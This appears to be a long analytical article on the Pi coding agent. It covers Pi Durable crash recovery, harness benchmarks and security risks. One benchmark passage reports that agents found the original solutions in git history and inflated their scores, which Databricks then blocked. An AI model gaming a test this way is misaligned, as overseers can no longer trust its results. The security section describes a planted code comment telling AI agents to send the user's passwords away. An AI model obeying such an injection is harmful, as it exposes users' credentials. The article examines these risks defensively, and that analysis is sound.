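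Databases solve this problem internally by saving several changes together or not at all. The payment service and Pi Durable's storage are separate systems, so they can't do that. No harness can fix this without support from the payment service, however carefully it saves its checkpoints.

Many payment services prevent duplicate charges by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with the request. If a second request has the same key, the service returns the first result without charging again. This works like a `requestId`, except that the outside service does the checking. The tool's author can then mark the tool as safe to repeat, provided the key is the same on every run.

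A random key generated on each run would be useless, and a key made from only the amount and the customer's name would not be enough. As AI Engineer's *harness engineering* points out, identical parameters can't show whether a caller meant one action or two. A customer may owe two separate charges of $40.

The tool call's ID is a better key, since it stays the same when the harness reruns the call. But if the model is told about an interruption and makes a new call, that call has a new ID, and the customer may be charged again. An invoice number works in both cases, because every attempt to collect that invoice then has the same key. Services often delete keys after a while, so an agent that resumes after a long outage should still check first whether the invoice has been paid.

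For a deployment, the author can have the tool look up the current version and stop if it is already the right one. The tool could still start a duplicate deployment, because a harness crash doesn't stop a deployment already running on another server, and the lookup may find the old version before that deployment finishes. The deployment service should therefore also report deployments in progress.

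Some actions, such as sending an email through a basic mail server, offer neither a key nor a way to check. The author should mark such a tool as unsafe and, if a duplicate would be serious, require a person to approve a second attempt.

### Forked conversations

A Pi Durable conversation can start empty or fork from another conversation at any message. The fork includes the original's history up to that message without copying it. Pi's session tree is similar, but the user works on one branch at a time, while in Pi Durable the original and its forks can all run at once.

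Suppose the Slack channel in Earendil's example contains 60 messages, and a colleague opens a thread under message 40, the agent's answer about the failed deployment. The application forks the conversation there. In the thread, the model receives the first 40 messages and whatever people write in the thread, but not messages 41 to 60. The channel's conversation doesn't include anything from the thread. If discussion in the thread reveals the cause of the failure, somebody has to post it in the channel before the agent can use it there.

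Ten threads under the same answer would share one stored copy of the 40 messages. This saves disk space, but the model still has to process those messages in every thread. The provider's prompt cache can make that cheaper if the threads use the same model, instructions and tools.

Forking separates the conversations but not the files they work on. If two threads ask the agent to change a project in the same folder, one can overwrite the other's work. The application can prevent this by giving each thread its own copy of the project as its working directory.

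### Several people steering one agent

Pi Durable is meant to let several people direct the same agent. Slack Code, which Slack's owner Salesforce launched in August 2026, has the same aim (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*). It puts Claude Code, Devin and other coding agents into dedicated channels, where a whole team can watch and steer them. Teams that only want to use an existing coding agent in Slack may find that easier. Pi Durable is for developers who want to build their own application, and it also works outside Slack.

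When several people use the same agent, one of them might write "focus on the tests" just as the agent finishes its work. The message could change the current run or start a new one, and the harness must do one or the other completely.

Earendil's developers worked on this problem in an earlier design called harness-v2, which *How pi Designs an Agent That Can Run for a Long Time* explains in detail. That design queues all changes to a conversation and handles them one at a time. If a message arrives as a run is ending, either the message comes first and the agent deals with it in the current run, or the run ends first and the message waits for the next one. The designers listed 12 such collisions and the two outcomes allowed for each.

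A fixed order doesn't settle disagreements between people. If one person tells the agent to deploy and another tells it to wait, both instructions end up in the transcript, and the model has to interpret them. A team that wants only certain people to approve deployments should enforce that rule in the deployment tool.

### Sub-agents as conversations

Pi Durable, like Pi, has no built-in sub-agents, but Earendil says developers can build them in a few lines of code. A tool starts a new conversation, gives it part of the job and waits for the answer.

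Auctor warns that guarantees for a single agent's loop don't automatically hold when agents call other agents. Suppose the main agent has a sub-agent search the logs, and the process dies halfway through. After the restart, the sub-agent continues from its last checkpoint, and the harness reruns the main agent's unfinished tool call. If that tool starts a new sub-agent every time it runs, two sub-agents are now searching the same logs.

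In Earendil's design, a sub-agent tool that is safe to repeat finds the sub-agent it started earlier and waits for its answer. The tool's author has to build in this behavior, and could do so by storing the job under an ID based on the original tool call, so that a rerun finds the same conversation.

This structure also partly addresses Zechner's complaint that users can't see what sub-agents do. Pi Durable stores a separate transcript of each sub-agent's conversation, which the application can show to the user.

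### Memory use and code size

A conversation in a Slack channel might go on for years. With SQLite, Pi Durable keeps only active transcripts, unfinished tasks and waiting submissions in memory. The rest stays on disk until it is needed.

Compaction keeps an active transcript from growing much beyond the model's context window. At roughly four characters per token, a 200,000-token window holds about 800,000 characters, or less than a megabyte of plain text. Storing the messages as objects takes somewhat more memory, and images can take far more. Still, a server could keep dozens of long conversations active in a modest amount of memory.

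Earendil also kept the code small enough for an agent to read. Excluding tests, it has about 15,000 lines, which take up 250,000 tokens for Claude. That is too many for a 200,000-token context window, but an agent seldom needs to read everything and can usually skip, for example, the 3,000 lines of storage code. Many developers will ask an agent to write their application, and an agent can make fewer wrong guesses about a library if it can read the source.

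### Did harness-v2 become Pi Durable?

The harness-v2 specification was a 3,446-line plan to rewrite the part of Pi that runs agents. *How pi Designs an Agent That Can Run for a Long Time* reports that Pi had just over 95,000 GitHub stars, compared with about 112,000 in early October, so the plan came before Pi Durable's release.

Before a tool runs, the harness saves a record of what it is about to do, including the ID that the result will have. When the tool finishes, the harness saves the result under that ID. After a crash, the new process looks for a result with that ID. If there is one, the work is done. If there is only the initial record, the process has to decide whether to repeat the action, and the specification has each tool declare in advance whether that is safe.

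The harness saves this declaration when the call begins and compares it with the current code after the crash. It repeats the call only if the tool is declared safe in both. This protects against changes a developer makes to the tool between the crash and the restart, such as making a tool that used to only write a file also send an email.

The specification also covers several problems that Earendil's short account of Pi Durable's crash rules leaves out:

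- A request might crash the process every time. The harness saves the number of attempts on disk, so restarting doesn't reset the count and the agent can't keep spending money forever.
- The harness records the cost of each request even if it throws the answer away. A crash just before this record can still lose the figure.
- New messages always go at the end of what the model receives. If somebody adds one while the model is answering, the harness holds it back until the answer is complete, because inserting it earlier would invalidate the prompt cache.
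- A sudden power cut may lose recent records. The design doesn't make the operating system write each record to the physical disk before continuing.

Much of this resembles Pi Durable, but there are differences:

| | harness-v2 | Pi Durable |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace the runtime inside Pi | Separate package for building applications |
| Parallel work | "Lanes", each a named position in one shared tree | Conversations, which can fork from each other |
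| Storage | SQLite or JSONL | Memory, SQLite, JSONL or the developer's own |
| Writing | One process per session | One process per storage |
| Interrupted tool call | Repeat if safe; otherwise record an interruption | Repeat if safe; otherwise tell the model |

Both designs also use a Slack thread as an example of parallel work. Pi Durable very likely grew out of harness-v2, at least in part, but this is an inference from their similarities, and Earendil has not confirmed it. Pi Durable may not include every safeguard in the specification, so the protection against power cuts and the limit on repeated attempts are worth checking in the code.

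Durability also adds overhead. In the specification, an ordinary exchange with one tool call produces at least six separate writes to storage. *How pi Designs an Agent That Can Run for a Long Time* concludes that this is probably not worthwhile for short, interactive sessions but is for jobs that run for hours. That seems too harsh for short sessions, because a write to a local file usually takes a few milliseconds at most, while a model often needs several seconds to answer. Most users wouldn't notice the delay, though writing to a distant database could be slower.

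### Absurd and Temporal

Earendil already had a durable execution system, Absurd, when it released Pi Durable. Ronacher first wrote about Absurd, which keeps everything in a Postgres database, in late 2025. In April 2026, when Absurd had been in production for five months, Ronacher (2026) reported in *Absurd In Production* that Earendil still used it mainly for agents, but also for scheduled jobs and other background work.

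With Absurd, a developer divides a task into steps, and the database saves the result of each. For an agent, each iteration of the loop can be a step. If the process crashes during the seventh step, Absurd restarts the task's code, loads the saved results of the first six steps, and reruns only the seventh.

Temporal is an older and much larger system. *Durable Agent*, by kiberonlabs, calls it the first thing that comes to mind for durable work and says it originally targeted financial technology and online shops. Companies run their own Temporal server or pay for a hosted one. The server keeps a history of each workflow, Temporal's term for a task. After a crash, Temporal also reruns the workflow's code from the start and supplies the results of finished steps from that history.

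Temporal places stricter limits than Absurd on the code between steps. It compares the rerun with the history, so the code has to make the same decisions each time. The code must get random numbers and the time from Temporal's own functions, which return the original values on a rerun. Absurd looks only at the steps, so the code between them can use ordinary clock and random number functions. Developers should still put a choice inside a step if it has to stay the same after a crash.

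The Pi Durable harness already contains the agent's loop, so the developer doesn't have to write it as a series of steps. The harness's checkpoints record where each task stopped.

| | Where the state is | What happens after a crash | How work spreads over machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi Durable | The storage the developer chooses | Each task continues from its last checkpoint | One process per storage |
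| Absurd | Postgres | The code runs again and skips finished steps | Workers take tasks from the shared database |
| Temporal | The Temporal server and its database | The code runs again and must match the recorded history | Workers take tasks from the server |

The last column shows Pi Durable's main limitation. Absurd can have many workers on different machines, all taking tasks from one database when they are free. InfoQ's *Implementing Durable Workflows on Postgres Without an External Orchestrator* explains the usual method. Postgres's SKIP LOCKED feature lets a worker skip tasks that another worker is claiming, and each claim is a lease that expires after a set time. If a worker dies, another worker takes over its task after the lease expires.

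A slow worker may still be running when its lease expires, so two workers can end up doing the same task. Absurd's developers had to improve how it handles claims and add a watchdog that stops broken workers. Pi Durable avoids duplicate work by allowing only one owner process, but if that process dies, all the conversations in its storage stop until a new process starts.

An application can still use many machines by dividing its conversations among several storages. Cloudflare does something similar for Flue, another agent framework, by running each agent in its own Durable Object with separate storage. A company with 500 Slack channels could give each channel its own storage and spread these storages across as many machines as it needs. The developer then has to send each message to the right process, and should keep conversations that need to fork from each other in the same storage.

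Putting Pi Durable's storage in a shared Postgres database would not by itself turn Pi Durable into Absurd, because one process would still own the data. kiberonlabs reports that Microsoft makes the same distinction for its own agent framework, between saving a checkpoint within one running system and recovering work across many interchangeable machines.

Absurd and Temporal have the same payment problem as Pi Durable. A worker can crash after charging a customer but before saving the result, so the tool still needs an idempotency key.

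Absurd suits a company that already uses Postgres and has many separate jobs to share among its servers. It has no built-in transcripts or forked conversations, so the developer has to add them. Pi Durable provides both and can run on a laptop with a single file, but the developer has to spread the work across machines.

People who want to keep using Pi itself can make it durable in other ways. Absurd's documentation shows how to make Pi's turns durable by saving every message as a checkpoint. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* introduces durable-harness, which does this for Pi, OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on Vercel's platform, in Postgres or on a laptop. *pi-spark*, an experimental project by an outside developer, adds a Postgres database and workers that can run Pi on several machines. It also rejects results from a worker that has lost its lease (fencing).

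### What "experimental" means

Keeping Pi Durable separate lets Earendil try new designs without disrupting people who rely on Pi, and the company asks developers to help improve the package. Some of its functions will probably change, so it is safer for anyone building on it now to stay on one version until they have tested the next.

Pi's home page was still promoting Pi Durable in November 2026, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. Nobody seems to have published an independent crash test or named a product that depends on it.

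The harness-v2 specification describes a useful test for crash recovery. The test program pauses the harness before every action that affects something outside it and copies the storage. It then restarts from each copy and runs the recovery twice, in case a second crash interrupts the first recovery. This was a plan for harness-v2, so it doesn't show that Pi Durable passes such a test. A developer could also run a rougher test by killing the process at random a few hundred times and counting lost or repeated actions.

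Absurd's first five months are a reason for caution about Pi Durable, which had been public for two months by early December 2026. Ronacher says Absurd's basic design held up well, but its developers had to fix deadlocks, in which processes wait for each other forever, and bugs caused by events arriving in an unexpected order. He adds that some of these problems appear only under real workloads.

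## Does a smaller harness produce better or cheaper work?

Earendil argues that Pi does as well as larger harnesses for less money. A longer prompt makes every request more expensive, and it may also distract the model with instructions irrelevant to the task. Earendil calls Pi's approach "context discipline", and said in August 2026 that the evidence increasingly showed it was cheaper and more performant.

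The opposing argument is that a model works best in its maker's harness. Anthropic and OpenAI can train a model with the tools it will later use and adjust those tools to the model's behavior. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained further on records from one harness scored up to 29 percentage points lower in another, while models without that training varied far less. Earendil accepts that the vendors' harnesses may have had an advantage a year earlier, but thinks it has shrunk because the leading models can now work in almost any terminal.

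To test either claim, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the harness. They also need repeated runs, because an agent rarely does the same thing twice. In another test that Liu and Han cite, scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

### The Databricks study

Earendil's main evidence comes from *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, which Databricks published on 8 July 2026. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues compared models and harnesses on Databricks' own code.

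Databricks started with recent code changes that engineers had written by hand and that came with good tests. For each change, it removed the engineer's solution and wrote a prompt that gave the goal without explaining how to reach it. It checked every task by hand and rewrote tests that would have rejected a correct but different solution. An agent passed a task if its code passed the tests, which it had not been given. Some scores in early runs looked too good, and Databricks discovered that agents could find the original solution in the project's git history, so it cut off access to the history.

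With the same model and reasoning effort, cost per task differed between Pi and the vendor's harness by more than a factor of two in some cases, while quality stayed the same. Gaba and colleagues attribute the cost difference mainly to Pi sending about a third as much context per turn. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* reports from the study's charts that GPT-5.5 used 1,235,000 tokens per task in Codex and 665,000 in Pi. With Opus 4.8 at high effort, Claude Code cost 2.08 times as much as Pi.

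| Configuration | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, high effort, Claude Code | 87% | $1.94 |
| Opus 4.8, high effort, Pi | 85% | about $0.93 |
| Opus 4.8, extra-high effort, Pi | 90% | $1.50 to $2.50 |

Earendil says that Pi with Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, at a significantly lower cost than Claude Code and Codex. Pi did have the highest pass rate, but that result is from the bottom row, where the model did more reasoning than in the other two rows. At equal effort, Pi's pass rate was two points lower than Claude Code's.

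The cost of Pi's best result is less certain. *Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark* (2026), a post on a site about Codex, gives a figure of $1.50, based on the chart. Other readers of the same chart estimate about twice the cost of the open model GLM 5.2, or roughly $2.50. If they are right, Pi's best result cost more than Claude Code's result at high effort.

Databricks did not publish the number of tasks, the number of runs or any margins of error. Gaba and colleagues warn that differences of a couple of points often even out in real work. Liu and Han calculate that even with 445 tasks, a comparison of single runs cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 5 points. Pi's three-point lead at extra-high effort and two-point deficit at high effort therefore mean little. The twofold saving is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since the token counts for GPT-5.5 show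 nearly the same pattern.

Databricks has products for switching between models and harnesses, so it benefits from the conclusion that no single vendor is best. But it has no obvious interest in Pi, and its post is more cautious than Earendil's. Gaba and colleagues caution against concluding that one harness is always cheaper or that the vendors' harnesses are worse. Earendil did not quote that sentence.

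The prompts were also unusually clear. A developer at another company that uses Pi heavily reported the same pattern of similar quality at lower cost on decently specified prompts, but said Pi failed much worse than the vendors' harnesses on poorly written ones. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because a longer system prompt can supply instructions the user left out.

### Shopify's repeated experiments

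Earendil's other example is pi-autoresearch, the extension that David Cortés built at Shopify. The user chooses a measurement to improve, such as how long a set of tests takes to run. The agent repeatedly changes the code, measures the result, and keeps the change only if the number improves. Shopify reported unit tests running 300 times faster, components of its React web interface loading 20% faster, and shorter build times in several projects.

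These figures compare Shopify's code before and after the experiments. They don't show whether Pi did better than other harnesses would have, because nobody ran the same loop in Claude Code or Codex. A 300-fold gain also suggests that the old tests wasted a lot of time, which another capable agent might have noticed too. Shopify and Earendil chose which results to report, so the figures don't show how many attempts produced no improvement.

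The Shopify case is better evidence that Pi is easy to extend, since Pi wrote an extension that Shopify found useful enough to apply to many projects. A large harness with an equally good extension system could have supported the same work, though Earendil presents this as a benefit of minimalism.

### Other tests of Pi

Three groups of researchers have compared Pi with other harnesses on the same models.

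*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) found by far the largest savings. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open models on 24 coding tasks, in both Pi and Claude Code. The fixed beginning of each request was 12 to 15 times longer in Claude Code, which also needed 2 to 7 times as many turns. Each success therefore cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code, though success rates were similar.

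Part of the reason was how often the agents checked their work. About half of all tool calls in Claude Code ran tests, compared with 22% in Pi. Across both harnesses, the runs with the most needless rechecking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none and were no more successful.

But these tasks were easy. In one large set of runs with ordinary prompts, 96.5% succeeded, so extra checking could add little. Short tasks also exaggerate the importance of the fixed prompt, because the transcript never grows long enough to outweigh it. That probably explains much of the difference between a factor of up to 30 here and a factor of two at Databricks. Claude Code also ran most of the models through a program that translated between formats, which is not how Anthropic designed it to work.

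Weinberger and Hozez also found that a harness's default reasoning effort can greatly affect cost. By default, DeepSeek's harness turns on intensive reasoning for every request. When they adjusted the effort to the task, the average cost of a run with Sonnet 5 fell from $0.28 to $0.07, and all 15 runs still succeeded. A comparison that leaves every harness on its defaults may therefore reflect differences in this setting more than anything else.

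The best evidence that Pi can improve quality comes from drug research. *TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 problems that require drawing a conclusion from laboratory data, with three runs per problem. On the three Claude Opus models tested in both harnesses, Pi scored an average of 4.4 points higher than Claude Code (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.8). On two GPT models, it scored an average of 5.5 points higher than Codex (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 9.8). Pi scored higher on each of the five models.

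It is not clear why Pi did better. Codex was at a disadvantage because it never showed the model any figures from the data, but Claude Code showed them more reliably than Pi did. Claude Code's higher rate of failed runs, 1.8% against Pi's 0.6%, accounts for only about a point of the gap. These were data analysis problems, so Pi's advantage may not carry over to a large codebase.

A test from November 2026 went against Pi. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, used 77 everyday tasks that depend on current information from the web, such as comparing products or planning a trip. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the results were:

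| Harness | Tasks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 25 | 32.47% |
| Goose | 17 | 22.08% |
| Pi | 16 | 20.78% |
| Qwen Code | 10 | 12.99% |

Codex comes from the company that made the model, so this result fits the argument for vendors' harnesses. Pi also has no web search by default, which may have lowered its score. But the 12-point gap between Codex and Pi could be chance. Huang and colleagues scored only one completed run per task, and the gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples.

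### Other small harnesses

Liu and Han's study is the most careful of the harness comparisons because it measures each difference against a rerun. It doesn't include Pi, but it includes mini-SWE-agent, an even smaller harness that gives the model only bash and has no compaction. Mini-SWE-agent's system prompt and tool definitions total 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code.

The two harnesses' pass rates on 445 tasks, averaged over four models, differed by 0.2 points, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than about one point either way. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. These results strongly support the claim that a minimal harness can match a large one on ordinary bug fixes.

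The costs are less favourable to minimalism. These are the averages per task from the first run on the 45 hardest tasks, in Chinese yuan except for Opus:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| HY4-Preview | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

mini-SWE-agent, the harness with the shortest prompt, was the most expensive for two of the four models and never cheaper than all the others. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it made 141 requests per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Its transcript grew with each request and was never shortened. Pi compacts its transcript and has separate file tools, so it may avoid some of this expense. Cost depends on the number of requests and how much history each request includes, as well as the length of the prompt. Caching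 also narrows the differences in cost.

Liu and Han also removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the shell. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks. A strong model can evidently manage with fewer tools, but the result also suggests that the extra tools don't hurt its performance much.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found an even sharper contrast between cost and quality. They ran Goose, OpenHands and OpenCode on 50 tasks with two models. Pass rates differed by no more than 8 points, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. It took only about 1.2 times as many turns, so nearly all the difference came from how many tokens it sent per turn.

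Other tests favour the vendors' own harnesses. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses with deepagents, which isn't tied to any vendor, on the same 80 private tasks. Deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. But deepagents has built-in planning and sub-agents, so these results don't show how a small harness would compare. Liu and Han found no visible advantage from running DeepSeek's model in DeepSeek's own harness. The model passed 21 of the 45 hardest tasks, within the range it reached in the other harnesses.

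Public leaderboard scores for the same model have varied widely between harnesses, but faulty tasks caused at least some of the gap. In April 2026, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a blog post, listed the scores of six harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 on that benchmark. They ranged from 58.0% for Claude Code to 81.8% for ForgeCode, which the blogger took as proof that the harness is everything. A month later, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and Claude Code's score with that model improved by 12.1%, the largest gain of any pair of harness and model the team showed.

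On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, the vendors' harnesses scored higher than the terminal-only Terminus 2. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, each with a margin of error of more than two points. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, but their margins of error overlap. None of the top five entries uses Pi.

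### Why the design of a tool matters

Two harnesses with equally short prompts can perform very differently if one has a better edit tool. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), also known as "The Harness Problem", Can Bölük tested three edit tool designs.

- In the patch format, which Codex uses, the model describes its changes in a special notation with strict rules.
- In the replace format, which Claude Code and Pi use, the model copies the old text exactly and supplies the new text.
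- In Bölük's own format, hashline, the harness labels every line with a number and a short code calculated from its contents. The model says which labels to replace. If the file has changed since the model read it, the codes no longer match and the harness rejects the edit.

Bölük took files from React, an open-source library for building web interfaces, and put a small bug in each, such as a reversed condition. He had 16 models try to fix 180 of these bugs in each format, three times. Patch was the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time, often enough to hide how well it could code. Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs with patch and 68.3% with hashline.

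That jump is weak evidence about Pi, which doesn't use patch. Hashline did as well as replace or better for most models, but the gains were much smaller. Bölük also had an interest in the result because he maintains oh-my-pi, a fork of Pi for which he developed the format. Correcting one line in a single file is also only a small part of a programmer's work.

Pi's edit tool shows how training can cause problems for a tool design. Newer Claude models sometimes add invented fields when they call it, and Ronacher's theory about the cause concerns how Claude writes arguments. Claude apparently writes a simple text argument as it is. When a tool takes a list of objects, as Pi's does, Claude has to write the list in JSON, a strict data format in which every quotation mark and line break in the code must be written as a special sequence of characters.

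The invented fields appeared just after the model finished a long piece of replacement code in this form, when it had to close the object or add another field. Claude Code's edit tool has one optional field at this level, called replace_all. Ronacher guesses that the model learned to expect an extra option but has no name for it in Pi's format, so it makes up a new one each time. This would explain why he found more than a dozen names, such as "matchCase" and "oldText2".

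The mistake appeared in long sessions where the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem, never after a simple request to edit a file, so short benchmark tasks could easily fail to trigger it. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the error rate. None of the OpenAI models Ronacher tried had the problem, although he couldn't yet test GPT-5.6.

Besides discarding invented fields, Claude Code accepts outdated field names and repairs damaged characters. In *The Minutiae of Tool-calling* (2026), Bölük argues that every harness needs code like this, and that a minimal harness is therefore "not what you want". He rates Pi's edit tool as merely OK because of its nested list. He thinks a tool with a few simple fields would be more reliable, particularly with small models.

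This is a good argument against a small program but not against a short prompt, because code that repairs a bad tool call runs inside the harness and adds no tokens to the request.

### Has anyone tested the features in version 1.0?

Most tests of Pi predate version 1.0. Le and colleagues published theirs in June 2026, Databricks in July, and Weinberger and Hozez in August. They used models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, all of which now have successors. Liu and Han included the current Opus 5.5, but not Pi. *Skill Roulette* (2026) compares Pi, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with models and settings from October, but it measures how often an agent loads a skill, not how well the agent does the task.

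Nobody seems to have published a test that turns Codemode, deferred tool loading, cache warming or virtual models on and off in Pi while keeping everything else the same. Ordinary coding benchmarks would hardly show these features' effects, because they seldom involve MCP servers, large sets of tools or long pauses. A useful test would need tasks with dozens of calls to outside services and realistic pauses, and would need to run each task with the feature on and with it off, several times each way.

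## What are the risks of running Pi and building on it?

The biggest risk for users is that, by default, Pi runs every command the model writes without asking first, and each command has the same access to the computer as the person who started Pi. Companies that build on Pi also have to keep up with frequent breaking changes, and everyone depends to some extent on Earendil and the model providers.

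### Running commands without permission

A model can do harm by mistake, for example by deleting the wrong folder. It can also do harm by following instructions that somebody has planted, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose a programmer downloads a project and asks Pi to fix a bug, and one of the files contains a comment with instructions for AI agents to send the user's passwords to a web address. The comment enters the transcript with the rest of the file, and the model may treat it as part of the job. With bash, the model could read the passwords and send them in a single command.

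Pi's own credentials are exposed in the same way. In *Pi Coding Agent*, an analysis of how to sandbox Pi, Agent Safehouse found that Pi keeps them in a plain JSON file that only the user's account can read. Pi's commands run under that account, so they can read the file too.

Many coding agents ask for approval before a potentially dangerous action. Software Mansion, a software company, points out that this improves security but prevents users from leaving the agent alone for long. To keep Pi's core small, Earendil leaves approval to extensions. Pi's *Run Pi safely* argues that safety comes from limiting what Pi can access, and that watching the transcript and reviewing changes do not create a security boundary.

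That argument is largely right. A user who approves a command to run a project's tests still doesn't know what the tests do, and people who approve dozens of commands an hour may stop reading them. But an approval prompt would let users catch some simple mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. ptgamr, in *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*, calls Pi's default productive but thinks an agent that can run any command "deserves a clearer security boundary".

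### Containers and Gondolin

The strongest practical defence is to run all of Pi in a container or virtual machine that holds only what the task needs. Pi's *Run Pi in an isolated environment* covers four options:

| Method | What runs inside | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Docker | All of Pi, including extensions | The project folder, any provider key the user passes in, and the network |
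| Docker Sandboxes | All of Pi, including extensions | The project folder and any network access the user allows |
| OpenShell, from Nvidia | All of Pi, including extensions | Whatever its policies allow |
| Gondolin | Pi's built-in tools and commands the user types after "!" | The project folder, Pi itself, other extensions and environment variables |

Earendil's Docker setup mounts the real project folder in the container, so the agent can still delete or damage everything in it. A backup or a copy in version control can help recover the files. The provider key is harder to protect, because Pi needs it to contact the model and any command in the same container can read it.

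Docker Sandboxes keeps the real key outside the sandbox. Pi receives a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real key when Pi sends a request to the provider. The user has to set this up before creating the sandbox and shouldn't run /login inside it, because Pi would then save a real credential there.

Gondolin, Earendil's own sandbox, is a small virtual machine that runs on the user's computer. Pi's tools run inside it, while the harness stays outside. This is convenient because Pi's interface and saved logins stay on the host, but an extension's own tools also run there unless the extension's author sends their work to Gondolin. Pi's MCP support is a built-in extension, so MCP tools presumably run outside Gondolin too.

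Commands in Gondolin also inherit the host's environment variables, which are named values that programs pass to each other. Many people supply provider keys this way, and a command in the virtual machine could print them. Earendil therefore warns users not to rely on Gondolin to protect credentials unless they remove these variables or change how the extension handles them.

ptgamr notes that isolating Pi in a container is awkward when the project itself uses Docker or other services on the host. Running Pi under a separate user account with access to few files is simpler but provides weaker isolation, because Pi still shares the operating system and network with everyone else on the machine.

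### Permission extensions

Extensions that ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands or that protect certain files, such as Earendil's examples, can stop a tool call only if they check the tool being called.

Outside developers acknowledge this limit. The *Security Policy* of one permission extension states that its rules cover only the bash tool, so the model could still change files with write or edit, or run code through a separate MCP tool. rhnvrm describes a similar gap in an extension that makes bash read-only. The restriction works only on Linux. On macOS and Windows, the extension shows a warning, which a user could miss, and lets bash run without restrictions.

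Such extensions help prevent accidents, but they are a poor defence against malicious instructions because the model has several other ways to do the same thing.

### What project trust covers

A project folder can contain its own Pi settings, extensions, skills and MCP servers. Loading an extension from a downloaded project would run a stranger's code before the user typed anything. Pi therefore asks whether to trust a folder that contains such files. If the user declines, Pi starts without them, although it may already have read the setting for where to store sessions.

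Trusting a folder affects only what Pi loads, not which commands the model can run. Pi reads AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md even in a folder the user has refused to trust. The malicious comment in the earlier example would be just as dangerous whether or not the user trusted the folder.

A saved decision also applies to subfolders unless a more specific decision exists. Someone who trusts the folder that holds all their projects will also trust anything they later download into it. Trusting each project separately is safer.

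When Pi runs from a script, it can't prompt the user about whether to load the project's extensions and settings, so by default it skips them. Users can change this default to "always", which is convenient for automated jobs on their own code but risky for jobs that test code submitted by outsiders.

### Packages from other people

An extension in a Pi package runs its code inside Pi with the user's full access. A package that contains only a skill or a prompt template runs no code of its own, but its text can lead the model to run harmful commands. Reviewing a package therefore means reading the instructions as well as the code.

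Automatic package installation is another risk. Since version 1.5.0, if a user starts Pi with a temporary npm package without specifying an exact version, Pi checks for a newer version at every start and installs it. If an attacker took over the package, Pi would install the malicious version the next time the user started Pi this way. Specifying an exact version prevents this. Once a user trusts a project, Pi also installs any missing packages listed in the project's settings.

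Pi depends on other people's code, and Earendil takes more care with it than many projects do. According to Pi's README, developers fix each direct dependency to an exact version and review dependency changes as they would code. They also set npm to ignore releases less than two days old, which gives others time to notice a malicious one. Their automated installs don't run the scripts that npm packages can include, which are commonly used to attack developers.

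Users' protection from untested dependencies depends on how they install Pi. Pi 0.75.4 introduced a file that fixed the versions of indirect dependencies, the packages that Pi's own dependencies need. Version 1.0.1 removed that file from the npm package, so developers who use Pi as a library can now choose other versions, but a plain npm installation may pick up a new indirect dependency that Earendil has never tested. The installer from Pi's website still fixes every version, so it is the safer choice for most people.

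Pinning dependencies to fixed versions also delays security fixes until Earendil publishes an update. Versions 1.5.0 and 1.6.0 updated undici, a library for web requests, because of published vulnerabilities.

### Documented flaws

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Earendil-Works/Pi-Coding-Agent package* (2026) lists four security flaws in Pi. OSV's *CVE-2026-54325* (2026) describes the one most serious for ordinary users. Before version 0.79.0, Pi loaded extensions from a project folder without asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker only had to get someone to start Pi in a project containing a malicious extension.

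GitLab's *CVE-2026-54325* (2026) rates that flaw as medium, 4.4 out of 10, partly because the victim has to open the project. But programmers routinely download and open strangers' code, and the extension could then use the victim's files, credentials and network. PT Security's *PT-2026-50492* adds that the update makes the decision explicit but leaves Pi's security model unchanged.

Two other flaws affected shared computers. The first let another user run code as the victim by preparing a folder where Pi would look for a temporary extension. The second might have let another user read provider credentials while Pi was saving them. According to Corgea's *Pi Agent* (2026), Paul Urian and Cosmin Alexa of the security company CrowdStrike reported the first flaw on 29 May 2026, and Earendil released a fix on 4 June. Corgea gives the same dates for the second.

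The fourth flaw affected sessions exported as web pages. Clicking an unsafe link from the conversation could run a script in the page.

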